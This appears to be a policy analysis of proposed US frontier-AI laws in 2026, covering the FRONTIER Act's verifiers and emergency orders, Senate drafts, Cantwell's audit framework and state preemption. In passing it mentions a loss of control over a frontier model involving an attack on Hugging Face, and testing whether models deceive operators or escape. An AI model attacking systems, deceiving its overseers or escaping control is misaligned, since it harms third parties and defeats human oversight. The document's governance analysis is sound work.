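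In other ways the bill is stronger than California's SB 53. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer choose all their own standards. The Attorney General could seek a court order requiring a company to comply, not only a fine. Companies would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

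The verifiers would judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which the Illinois auditors will not do. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the right question in principle, but answering it requires the same probabilities that nobody knows well.

A company could release a model without first passing this assessment. If the verifier found its safeguards inadequate, the company would have to publish a redacted report and explain within 14 days what it planned to do. The bill itself would not require the company to follow the verifier's advice, although later regulations might.

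The verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be badly protected, which would give it a reason to be strict. But the company would choose its own verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The coverage threshold is another weakness. Officials could raise the 10^26 figure but not lower it, even though training is getting cheaper. An equally dangerous model trained with less computation would fall outside the whole bill, including the emergency power.

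### How an emergency order would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could act before release, because the power covers a model's development and its use inside the company as well as its sale.

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model is too dangerous. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
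2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for one, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the developer the evidence and bears the burden of proof.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary gives written reasons. The order lasts up to 90 days, and renewing it requires a fresh finding.
4. **Court review.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise.

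Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Each order would have to state its basis, the conditions for lifting it and, if the developer could fix the problem, how to do so. Congress would get a copy within three days. These rules would have supplied much of what the four House members asked Lutnick for in June.

They would not have guaranteed a quick hearing before a judge, though. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and courts could not have reviewed a provisional order in that time unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer's first hearing would have been before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose.

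The government's burden of proof is also lighter than the term "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk and, like SB 53, requires only that a catastrophic risk be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the bill would require the Secretary to show that a material risk exists now, not that a disaster is likely or close. A 5 per cent chance of a pandemic might well qualify. At the hearing the Secretary would need only "adequate evidence", and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

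The Secretary could perhaps block many of the hundred models with mixed results. This makes the power more useful against an uncertain danger, but also easier to misuse against a company the administration dislikes. The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published relevant methods, so a Secretary who wanted to avoid the assessment would have a reason not to publish any.

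The bill is meant to prevent improvised restrictions like those of June. It would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But in his letter, Lutnick gave foreign military use as his reason. A future Secretary could give the same reason and use export law again, and a court would have to decide whether it was the real one.

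In the earlier example of a biological danger found in May, a very large company's verifier could ask for the test results and would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of deciding that the risk was imminent. The Secretary could then stop the June release. A developer in the lowest tier has no verifier, so the Secretary might first learn of the danger from the report the developer publishes on the day of release.

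### The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft and the Cantwell framework

Three senators worked on another bill over the summer: Republican majority leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They have not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based mainly on Senate aides, that the bill would give developers a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

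The senators had not settled how much power the government would have, or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz said he would like a role for "independent judges". The choice of tester matters because a government that has to prove danger needs reliable evidence. If it depends on testers who answer to the developer, it may rarely have enough to use its power.

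On 10 September it looked as if the senators might introduce the bill within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later there were disagreements over how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

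Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. Her framework comes closest to a general approval requirement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write safety standards, and that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them.

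This would be a licence in practice, even if a private auditor issued it. In the example of the hundred models, an auditor who was unsure whether a model met the standards could not confirm that it did, so the model would have to wait. But if NIST wrote standards that only required certain tests and safeguards, a developer could meet them and still have worrying test results.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell has not decided how to enforce the standards, though a committee aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. The aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, and that outside testers might check whether models deceive their operators or escape. Cantwell's position has become considerably stricter since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored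 a bill for voluntary testing standards.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes another way to define what an auditor or official should look for. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as they do with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens, and set safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while models were being built. The framework does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release. Agreed hazard levels would be useful with or without that power, because companies and the government would both know what they had to prove.

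### Positions on blocking models and on state law

Some developers support giving governments the power to block models. Anthropic called for this in a policy framework published on 10 June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). Two days later, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes that suspension and the delay of GPT-5.6 as a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

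In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. They wanted more examination of models before release but did not ask for the government to approve each one. Many safety groups could therefore accept a law that does not require a general licence.

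The argument over state law may be harder to settle. The June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The FRONTIER Act would override state law on fewer subjects, but with no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws as the Act's targets.

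The bill is stricter than those laws in several ways, so states would mainly lose the freedom to do more later. It would stop them from requiring developers to get a model approved on catastrophic-risk grounds before releasing it. If Congress then failed to update its own law, no state could fill the gap. States could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI.

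On the other side, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute response to Cantwell, that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state rules. Londono calls a patchwork of different laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". This argument is stronger when states impose conflicting duties than when they copy each other, as New York largely copied California.

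Conservatives are also divided on overriding the states. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, called it a "non-starter". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That ban was much broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act, so the vote does not show that a narrower ban would fail.

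### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January. Cantwell could chair the Commerce Committee again, which would let her hold hearings on her framework and draft it as a bill. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges that strong AI legislation is now much more likely but would still need President Trump's signature.

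Trump has given mixed signals on AI regulation. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house of Congress, so a bill he opposed would need many Republican supporters.

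Trump might accept a power to block particular models more readily than a rule that makes every frontier model wait, since the administration has already used export law to block two models. But the FRONTIER Act would also limit what the president could do without following its procedure, and Trump may prefer to keep the freedom he had in June.
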